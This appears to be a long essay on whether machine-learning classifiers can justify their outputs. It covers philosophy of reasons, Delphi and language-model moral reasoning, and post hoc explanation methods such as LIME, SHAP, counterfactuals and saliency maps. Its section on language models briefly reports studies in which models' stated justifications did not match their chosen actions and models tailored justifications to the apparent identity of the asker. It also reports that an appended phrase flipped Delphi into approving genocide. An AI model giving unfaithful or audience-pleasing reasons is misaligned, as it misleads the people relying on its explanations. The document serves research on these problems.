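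It is hard to say how much of the reason for a rule someone should give. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go from tooth staining to the chemistry of bone, and someone could ask "why?" again at every step. Clancey noticed that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, and that nobody asks why people don't want black teeth. But an explanation can satisfy people without being true. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research discredited that explanation, but it remained a useful way to remember a sound rule.

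### An argument that classifiers cannot justify

The gap in MYCIN's rules suggests a more general argument about label-trained classifiers, which output only a label or a score.

1. To justify an output is to offer a consideration that counts in favour of it (a normative reason) and to answer challenges to that consideration.
2. A label-trained classifier only maps inputs to labels.
3. Anything that only maps inputs to labels has no consideration to offer and no means of answering a challenge.
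4. So a label-trained classifier cannot justify its outputs.

Georgia's parole formula fits this description well. A prisoner may object that a court acquitted him after two of his four felony arrests. The formula takes in only a count of arrests and produces only a number, so he can't enter his objection or get a reply from it. The argument doesn't imply that the number is wrong or that the Board could not defend it.

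The idea that justifying means giving reasons and answering for them owes much to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he asked when a person's remark "This is green" expresses knowledge. He thought it takes more than reliably saying so when, and only when, she is looking at something green in normal conditions. He called the view that this is enough the "thermometer view". Her remark has authority because others can infer from it that something green is there. Sellars argued that to know the thing is green, she must recognise this authority herself, which means knowing that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things. To describe someone as knowing something is therefore to place her in "the logical space of reasons, of justifying and being able to justify".

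Sellars held that nobody can know that one thing is green without already knowing general facts about when remarks like "this is green" are reliable. This seems to make the first piece of knowledge impossible to acquire. Sellars replied that a child can spend years saying the right words in the right circumstances before her remarks express knowledge. Later she can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence that her reports are reliable. Her early training looks a good deal like supervised learning, with adults supplying the labels. So on Sellars's view, learning from labels doesn't prevent a learner from giving reasons later, as long as she also comes to know when her reports are reliable.

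In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees red things. Both respond reliably, as does a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees and, in a way, a lump of iron that rusts in wet surroundings but not in dry ones. For Brandom, the person differs from all of these because she has a practical grasp of what follows from "That's red" and what it follows from. Unlike the parrot, she treats it as following from "That's scarlet", implying "That's coloured" and ruling out "That's green".

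Grasping a concept means connecting it with others, so nobody can have only one. A classifier that labels comments "toxic" makes no such connections. Its output doesn't link "toxic" to "likely to hurt somebody" or rule out "a kind thing to say". Adding more labels doesn't necessarily help. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models that could output "high sugar content" as well as "violation", but the models had learned the two as separate answers.

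Brandom's test concerns what someone can do with a claim and requires no skill in formal logic. In one of his examples, anyone who understands "east" and "west" and hears that Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton can tell that Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh. The parrot is therefore a weaker argument against machines in general than it first appears, because it counts only against systems that respond without drawing inferences. Researchers can investigate whether a particular machine draws them.

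### Chicken sexers

Some people seem to be in much the same position as the classifier. Egg producers want to remove male chicks as soon as possible, since they eat feed and will never lay, but most people can't tell the sexes apart for the first month or so. Professional chicken sexers can do it on the day the chicks hatch. They turn out the chick's rear opening and look for half a second at a bump about the size of a pinhead. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy.

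Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that expert sexers say they often have no idea how they decide. One recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Their training resembled supervised learning, in that trainees sorted live birds and experts checked their answers. If a sexer like this is entitled to say "male", it seems that a person can be justified without offering any reason.

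In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) found that the sexers could say more than this reputation suggests. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 pictures. In the circled areas, the bump, which sexers call the bead, was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When the researchers showed Carlson sketches of the two shapes, he agreed that the difference indicated the sex.

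They then tested whether that difference was enough. People with no experience sorted the 18 pictures, spent about a minute reading a sheet that showed where to look and what shape to look for, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. Five professionals sorted the same pictures. Most of the pictures showed rare or difficult types, so the researchers also estimated how each group would do if the types were as common as in ordinary flocks.

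| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Estimate for an ordinary mix of chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

A comparison group that took the test twice without instruction did slightly worse the second time, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. Before instruction, the pictures that novices got wrong correlated only weakly with the ones professionals got wrong (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the professionals had been relying on much the same difference in shape that the novices were taught.

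The novices could not have done the job in a hatchery. Handling a chick takes skill, and a professional can squeeze the bead to see its shape better, which is impossible with a photograph. The professionals also said they matched birds to remembered "types", and Biederman and Shiffrar think they needed to do this for rare chicks whose beads don't show the usual difference. So the sheet covered a large part of what the experts did, but probably not the part behind the remark "There was nothing there".

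Like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the sheet also gives a criterion, roundness, without explaining why male chicks should have round beads. This hardly matters for sorting chicks, because sexers could show that the criterion worked without knowing why. When they disagreed about a bird, they cut it open on the spot and looked at its sex organs. The tetracycline rule is about what to do, and nobody can check it by looking inside the patient. Anyone defending it has to explain why giving a child the drug is bad and how bad it is compared with the alternatives. A parole score is more like the chick criterion when the Board treats it as a forecast of arrest, and more like the tetracycline rule when the Board uses it to recommend a longer stay in prison.

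Even a sexer who couldn't describe the bead at all could defend her judgement by citing her record, which hatcheries kept carefully. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer lost money if her accuracy fell below about 97.2 per cent. Whether a good record can replace reasons is a separate issue, but citing it is at least a way to answer a challenge, and it meets Sellars's demand that the speaker know her reports are reliable. She also knows what follows from "male", such as that the bird will never lay and will grow a rooster's comb. The classifier can only output "male" or "female", so it can't cite its record or say what follows from its label.

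Horsey doubts that the sexers are unusual. Hardly anyone can say how they recognise a chair or a tiger, and people's beliefs about how they recognise things are often wrong. For example, most readers think they recognise whole words at a glance, but in experiments he describes, people asked whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests they were turning letters into sounds without noticing. If justification required an accurate account of how one recognised something, people could not justify most of their judgements about what they see.

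The sexers therefore force a change in the argument. Justifying a judgement can't require stating the cue that produced it, but it can still require offering some consideration in its favour and having some ability to respond when others question it. Doctors often can't do more than this either. Clancey reports that when he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. They could still look for the reason, or recognise it when someone suggested it.

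### Treating a system as if it had beliefs

A different response is that people already know how to find reasons in the behaviour of something they can't see inside, because they do it with one another. Dennett called this the intentional stance. One can predict a chess computer's moves from the laws of physics or from its design, but it is far easier to treat it as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

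Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies the idea to label-trained systems. He argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and goals is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided the explanation also predicts what the system will do. When town councillors vote to ban tall buildings, people ask which two or three considerations mattered to most of them and argue about whether those were good ones, without asking what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli sees no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard when they do the same kind of job.

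Zerilli's main example is a neural network that predicts reoffending from 80 features. He counts both the facts fed in about a prisoner and the generalisations learned in training among its beliefs. One such generalisation, simplified, might be that a prisoner over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. Anyone who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score, and can start to argue about whether the generalisation is fair. If the network had instead linked high risk to Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, Zerilli says, knowing this would be enough to challenge the score in law.

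He acknowledges the limits of this kind of explanation. It only lets someone who already knows the standards of lending or sentencing judge whether the decision meets them. The only goal it attributes to a risk-scoring system is to produce the outputs the system learned to produce. Knowing what the system "believes" is also sometimes not enough to decide what to do. One medical system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered better than others, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the system "believed" asthma was a good sign could not tell whether to act on it.

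Prediction is also a weak test of which reason produced an output. In the earlier example of hearts and kidneys, both beliefs would predict the system's output equally well. Zerilli accepts a version of this point when he considers a risk-scoring system that ignores race but uses criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race. He calls an explanation that cited race valuable because it might predict the scores well, but he agrees that it would be somewhat misleading. The difference between that explanation and one that cited criminal history and age could matter a great deal to a prisoner deciding what to contest.

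Brandom's parrot poses a further problem, because one can predict its squawks by supposing that it believes the thing in front of it is red. If good prediction were enough for belief, the parrot would have that belief too. Zerilli could accept this, because his concern is whether people can assess the decision, and they often can. But on his account, a person works out what the system's "beliefs" are and decides whether they are good. His account therefore doesn't answer the argument that a classifier cannot itself justify anything.

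### The Chinese room

That argument also depends on classifiers outputting only labels. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle considered a machine without that restriction. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes and follows the rules to send back other shapes. These are such good answers that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle says that he would understand no Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either.

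Critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics can say that this begs the question, since his head might then contain two sets of abilities, and his failure to understand Chinese would show only that the English-speaking set doesn't include that understanding. Others proposed connecting the room to cameras and mechanical arms, so that the symbols were tied to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the camera signals would just be more symbols for him to look up.

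The people outside Searle's room could pass in "Why?" like any other question, and could object to the answer. If the room's replies were as good as Searle supposes, they would include considerations supporting its answers and responses to objections. They would also connect "red" with "coloured" and "not green" as reliably as any speaker does, so as far as behaviour can show, the room would pass Brandom's test, which the parrot fails. Someone who still denies that the room justifies anything must think that justifying requires something more, perhaps conscious understanding or responsibility. A person who gives a careless or dishonest reason can be blamed for it, but it is unclear what blaming the room would amount to.

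The dispute matters less to somebody who only wants to know whether a decision was right. A doctor who reads on a slip from the room that tetracycline would stain a child's teeth has a good reason to choose another drug, whatever happened inside the room. The dispute matters more if the doctor has to rely on the room to detect when that reason doesn't apply.

### Delphi and language models

Delphi is an intermediate case between a classifier and a system that can answer questions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a language model further trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. A user types in an action, and Delphi returns a short verdict. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It also classed exploding a nuclear bomb to save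 your child as wrong.

MYCIN's tetracycline rule could not make exceptions like these. Delphi's verdicts changed in response to a relevant consideration, although nobody had written a rule about bears. But Delphi gave no reasons for its verdicts. A user who wanted to know why saving a child made the difference could only type in more cases and try to infer the reason from the answers, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with the chick pictures. Nor can a moral verdict be checked by dissection, as a chick's sex can. The obvious check was to ask more people, but the labels had also come from people's judgements.

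Users soon found that the exceptions were unreliable. Adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could change the system's judgment from disapproval to approval, even for genocide. The phrase often does make an action more acceptable, so a system that has learned this pattern without the reason behind it will tend to apply it even where the phrase should make no difference.

General-purpose language models can give reasons for their answers and respond to objections. When asked about tetracycline for a six-year-old, a current model can cite the damage to teeth, and if the user replies that the child may die, it can explain why that changes the answer. It can also give Brandom's examples of what follows from something being red, and many others. These models learn partly from labels, including people's choices between answers. Like any classifier, they map inputs to outputs, but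 their inputs can be objections and their outputs can be reasons. The claim that a label-trained system only maps inputs to labels is therefore false of them, and the argument against classifiers doesn't apply to them.

These models may still have learned to produce reasons the way Delphi learned to produce verdicts. Haas and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their distinction between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to give them for morally appropriate reasons. A model could imitate moral reasoning well enough to pass tests of performance without having any stable commitments.

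In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), researchers had leading models write rubrics listing what a good moral analysis of a case should cover. The models' rubrics contained 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in rubrics written by people. This is good evidence that the models can find the relevant considerations, which is what MYCIN's rules left out. The researchers accept that the relationship between performance and genuine competence raises deep philosophical questions.

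*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) is more sceptical. It examined 13 models using a scale of moral development on which the highest stages appeal to general principles, and found that the models overwhelmingly used the language of those stages, whatever their size or design and however the prompts were worded. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, taught the models to sound mature, though it describes this link as an inference from correlation. The language alone is weak evidence against the models, since a system that learned from adults' writing could be expected to write like an adult. A more worrying result is that in some of the models the stated justification did not match the chosen action. Zerilli thought people could safely take a label-trained system's "reasons" at face value because such systems were too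 simple to have hidden motives. Whether people can do the same with models that write their own justifications needs testing, even if those models have no hidden motives.

Studies of models' internal activity also leave open whether models understand the reasons for the criteria they apply. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that broad moral categories can be identified from this activity, so the models have learned more than a list of approved phrases. It also cites work from 2024 in which models' judgements of particular cases didn't always match the abstract principles they endorsed, and a 2022 study in which models adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Newer models may behave differently.

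There is also disagreement about how much to require of a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Few people would demand all that before accepting a reason for avoiding tetracycline. A less demanding test, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* attributes to Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), is whether a system's justification survives critical scrutiny. This is close to the requirement that whoever justifies an output should be able to answer challenges. But the test would need to check consistency between conversations, because a model that fits its reasons to whoever is asking could satisfy two critics separately with contradictory justifications.

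## Explanations computed after the decision

Most systems trained on labels output only a score or a category, so people who want a reason usually rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate program computes after the system has produced its output. Many of these programs work without access to the system's internals, by feeding it altered versions of a case and recording how the output changes.

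Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. For a prisoner deciding what to contest, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none, because it leads him to challenge the wrong thing.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* They reasoned that a system too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply on inputs similar to a given case. Suppose a system has classified the comment "You are a damned fool" as toxic. LIME explains this decision in four steps.

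1. It makes variants of the comment by deleting words at random, such as "You are a fool" and "You damned fool".
2. It runs each variant z through the system and records the score, f(z).
3. It gives each variant a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original comment and σ sets how fast the weight shrinks as that distance grows.
4. It fits a linear model g that uses only a few of the words, choosing the word weights that make the total Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² as small as possible.

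The word weights in g are the explanation. If the system only detects swearing, variants with "damned" score 1 and the rest score 0, so "damned" gets a weight of 1 and the other words get 0. If the system detects attacks, "fool" should get a large share of the weight. LIME can therefore distinguish two rules that fit all the labels equally well, which accuracy on the labels cannot do.

Ribeiro and colleagues' most useful example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly. LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The researchers then tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, where such headers would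 not help, and its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. This confirmed, without relying on LIME, that the classifier had depended on the headers.

The researchers also asked online workers with no training in machine learning to repair the classifier. Ten people read LIME's explanations and marked words that should not count, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person. Five new people then worked on each of those classifiers, and five more worked on each of the resulting classifiers. Each chain of three people took just under 11 minutes. The repaired classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

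In a better-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its outputs. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with the parts that LIME identified as influential.

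| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who named snow as a likely cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations correctly showed the flaw the researchers had built in, and the students drew the right conclusion from them. But no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. The newsgroup study is better evidence on that point because it had people choose between the original classifier and a cleaned-up one, and they were good at picking the better one.

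LIME can explain an output only in terms of the pieces of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a system that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint. The tint covers the whole picture, so no list of important patches can describe what the system responds to.

### Dividing a score among the features

Another family of methods starts from a problem in game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide what they have won together. His answer was to imagine the members joining one at a time, credit each with the difference made on joining, and average that credit over every possible order. To explain a system's output, one treats the features as the team and the output as the winnings. The share of feature i is

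φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The number of features is n, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are available. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In Georgia's parole formula, the effect attributed to a feature can depend on the order in which features are changed. With the missing constant set to zero, the 60-year-old in the earlier example scores 0.102, and a 25-year-old with the same record plus gang membership scores 0.521. Starting from the older man, changing age first adds 0.284, and gang membership then adds 0.135. In the opposite order, gang membership adds 0.062 and age adds 0.357. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.321 for age and 0.098 for gang membership,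 which sum to the difference of 0.419.

Seven features can join in 5,040 orders, which a computer handles easily. But the number of sets doubles with each extra feature, and 80 features have more than 10²⁴ sets. Most systems also can't run with some of their features missing, so v(S) needs a definition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a method called SHAP to address both problems. It defines v(S) as the average output over all cases that match this one on the features in S. Because that average is hard to compute, SHAP usually treats the features as independent and replaces the missing ones with values from other people's records. One version then estimates all the shares at once by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

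The independence assumption can produce implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with forty felony arrests, and the system's output for them affects the explanation. In SHAP's favour, Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three desirable properties. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the output being explained and the average output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls if the system changes so that the feature contributes more.

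For a linear score the calculation becomes very short. The order no longer matters, and with independent features each share is the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value:

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Georgia's formula computes a linear sum, then converts it into a score. The table below explains the sum of −0.465 for the 25-year-old with no gang record by comparing him with an invented group of prisoners. They are 40 on average, with an average of six felony and four misdemeanour arrests. A quarter are serving time for a property offence, and none has any of the formula's other risk factors. The last column instead compares him with an invented group who are all 25 but otherwise have the same averages.

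| | His value | Invented average | Share, compared with all prisoners | Share, compared with 25-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at admission | 25 | 40 | +0.735 | 0 |
| Felony arrests | 4 | 6 | −0.186 | −0.186 |
| Misdemeanour arrests | 2 | 4 | −0.104 | −0.104 |
| Property offence | Yes | 25% | +0.213 | +0.213 |
| Average sum for the group | | | −1.123 | −0.388 |
| His sum | | | −0.465 | −0.465 |

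His sum is well above the average for all prisoners, mainly because he is young. It is slightly below the average for other 25-year-olds, and in that comparison his age is not a reason for the difference. Both columns are correct, but each depends on the comparison group.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that all feature attributions, which give each feature a share of the output, depend on choices such as what to compare the case with and what it means for a feature to be absent. They want anyone who publishes attributions to state those choices. For example, a prisoner who objects that the formula penalises youth needs a comparison with older men. A board that wanted to avoid the subject could compare him with men of his own age and give him accurate numbers that don't address his objection.

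### Finding the nearest different answer

A counterfactual explanation avoids shares and states a small change in the input that would have changed the output. In the example that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use to introduce the idea, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement for a case x, a computer looks for an altered case x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

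λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the system's output for the altered case, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The number λ sets how much reaching y′ matters compared with staying close, and the computer raises it until the output is near enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. This prevents income from dominating merely because it is measured in thousands of pounds. It also tends to favour answers that change only a few features, so they are short enough to explain.

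They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. Even this network has 941 weights, too many to explain one by one. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For Black students, these always included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the output.

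The results of the same experiment depended heavily on the measure of distance. With a simpler measure that ignored each feature's spread, the search returned students with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

Wachter and colleagues hope that counterfactuals will help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. Consider the 25-year-old in Georgia again, now with gang membership on his file, which puts him in the middle risk band. Any one of three changes would have put him in the lowest band: being four years older on admission, having two fewer felony arrests, or having no gang record. He now understands fairly well what the result depended on, but he can't act on any of these to get a better one. The list does help him contest the score if one of the facts is wrong. For example, if a guard confused him with somebody else when recording the gang membership, he knows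 that correcting the record would change his band.

A search can also return an answer from a range where the system had no training data. For example, a lending system might approve incomes above £45,000 and also, through an accident of training, a narrow range around £33,000 that included no past borrowers. For the applicant with an income of £30,000, the search would return £33,000 because it is closer, and she would base her financial plans on an error in the system.

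In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) devised a test for counterfactuals. A counterfactual passes if small steps that never change the output can connect it to a correctly classified training example with the same output. They applied the test to a random forest, a system that combines many decision trees, trained on records of reoffending. For 81 per cent of the people in the test data, some nearby counterfactuals failed. On average, about 27 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals failed.

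These figures describe how many bad answers were available, but the search methods rarely returned them. Laugel and colleagues tried three existing methods on the people for whom more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals failed, and 94 to 98 per cent of the answers passed. On a small dataset of iris flowers, only 63 per cent passed for two of the methods. Logistic regression has no such isolated pockets, so a formula like Georgia's avoids this problem.

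Laugel and colleagues use "justified" to mean only that past cases support a counterfactual. If the labels on those cases are arrests, the cases support a prediction about arrests.

### Maps of influential pixels

For pictures, the explanation is usually a saliency map, an image whose bright areas mark the pixels that mattered most. The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "wolf" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it computes the gradient backwards through the network's layers, which gives much crisper maps. GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer and gives a coarse blob.

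People had tended to judge saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network, produces pictures very similar to some of these maps. They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

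The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, gave almost the same maps however much of the network was scrambled. Those maps mostly showed the outlines in the photograph, so they would have been little help to someone looking for a flaw in the network.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so the map still looked like an explanation. But the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the randomising began. The same happened with the network trained on shuffled labels, where the map for a handwritten zero still showed a zero. An analyst who saw only that map could easily take it as evidence that the network had learned to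 recognise digits.

Researchers still use the tests on newer systems. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to show which patches it relies on, and its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test, but only as one diagnostic among others, because later work has found shortcomings in it. The tests can only rule methods out. A map that changes with the weights depends on the network in some way, but it could still highlight the wrong pixels.

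*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that bigger networks don't reliably solve the problem either. It scored maps partly by whether the bright areas fell on the object in the picture. This is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because a faithful map for the wolf classifier would highlight the snow and score poorly.

### When explanations disagree

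Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of them, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy was a reason for the refusal in one explanation and a reason against it in another.

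To measure how much explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on seven features of each defendant to reproduce the high and low ratings of COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use. They explained its outputs with six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and compared how each pair of methods ranked the features. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. The methods disagreed more about a network that classified news stories, where the features were words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with the same large patches (average correlation 0.90), but two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of about zero.

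The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with machine learning and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Recent results are similar. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a system that predicts credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The system also used a language model to turn the attributions into prose. The prompt included only four features, which carried 72.3 per cent of the total attribution on average, so it left out more than a quarter of the attribution.

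Even a single method can give unstable explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced the exact values of one feature with a few broad ranges, as a developer might replace exact ages with age groups, while leaving the prediction model fixed. This changed the predicted class in at most 5.8 per cent of cases. But in up to 94 per cent of cases, the prediction stayed the same while SHAP's shares changed substantially in size. The ranking of the features hardly changed. LIME's shares already varied between runs on identical inputs, and the switch to ranges mostly changed them no more than that. The experiment covered one feature in one dataset, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

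Sarpong and Commey think two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may be computing different quantities, just as the two columns for the Georgia prisoner are answers to different questions. This accounts for much of the disagreement, but not for differences between two runs of LIME, which are noise. It also gives little help to someone choosing a method unless they already know which question matters.

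*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more practical approach and trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Such agreement is convenient, but it has to come from a real change in how the model works, because two methods that miss the same thing would also agree.

Better methods cannot remove a further source of instability, which arises when two features are closely correlated and equally useful, such as an applicant's income and the ratio of debts to income. A system can rely mainly on either, and retraining it on the same data with a different random seed may switch it from one to the other with little effect on its accuracy. A ranking of the features must then change too, or it will be wrong about one of the two systems. The only alternative is to declare a tie, which means giving up a complete ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give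 a computer-checked proof of this in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

They recommend training at least 25 versions of a system, averaging the attributions and reporting ties where the versions disagree. This gives a more stable account of which features are useful for predicting the label. But a lender usually refuses an applicant based on the output of one version. If that version relied on her income, an average over 25 others doesn't explain why she was refused. And if a random seed determined whether it relied on income or debt ratio, a faithful explanation has to name a feature that mattered by chance.

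### Which way a feature pushes

People usually want an attribution to work out what would happen if something were different. Suppose a lender's score for approving loans depends only on income. An applicant scores 0.6 and the average score is 0.5. SHAP's shares have to add up to the difference between her score and the average, so income gets +0.1. This doesn't show that a higher income would raise her score. The share depends only on her score and the average, so it would be +0.1 even if the score fell just above her present income.

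Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average. It is linear if, when a system adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the system comes from a class flexible enough to include certain simple bent lines and surfaces, as neural networks do.

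Under these conditions, for any share given to a feature and any behaviour near the case in question, some system in the class has both. Someone who sees only the share therefore can't tell whether more income helps or hurts. If a way of reading the shares is right at least 80 per cent of the time for every system in which more income helps, it is right no more than about 20 per cent of the time for some systems in which more income hurts. A person who ignored the shares and said "helps" 80 per cent of the time would do equally well.

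This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for the systems people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables and three collections of pictures. They tested whether attributions showed which direction a feature pushed the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the right answers by changing the feature and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the simple gradient did much better on some of the tables, probably because they concentrate on the network's behaviour near the case being explained, but no method did much better than guessing on the pictures.

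The theorem doesn't apply to linear formulas. In the Georgia example, dividing the share for age, +0.735, by the difference of −15 years gives the weight of −0.049. But a prisoner who read "age: +0.735" without knowing the average could easily think that being older would have raised his score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing the system directly. For example, one can find out whether a higher income would help an applicant by changing the income and looking at the output. This can take many trials when several features matter together. They estimate that about 20,000 trials would be enough to detect, more than 90 per cent of the time, whether a fairly smooth system is sensitive to a group of ten pixels. The company running the system can do this easily, but an applicant generally can't run any trials.

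### Debugging, contesting and justifying

The best argument for these methods is that they help developers find faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a system, and the evidence supports that modest claim. A developer who sees that snow is highlighted can photograph a husky in the snow and check how the system labels it. If the explanation was misleading, the test will show it with little effort wasted. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to trace a problem to the message headers, then confirmed it by testing on the web pages.

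Explanations can also help people contest decisions, especially those based on false information. Errors in an explanation do more harm in these cases. If a more complicated system replaced Georgia's formula, a prisoner disputing his score would have to trust whichever explanation he received. The institution would also choose the explanation method, and the results on disagreement suggest that it would often have several different explanations to pick from.

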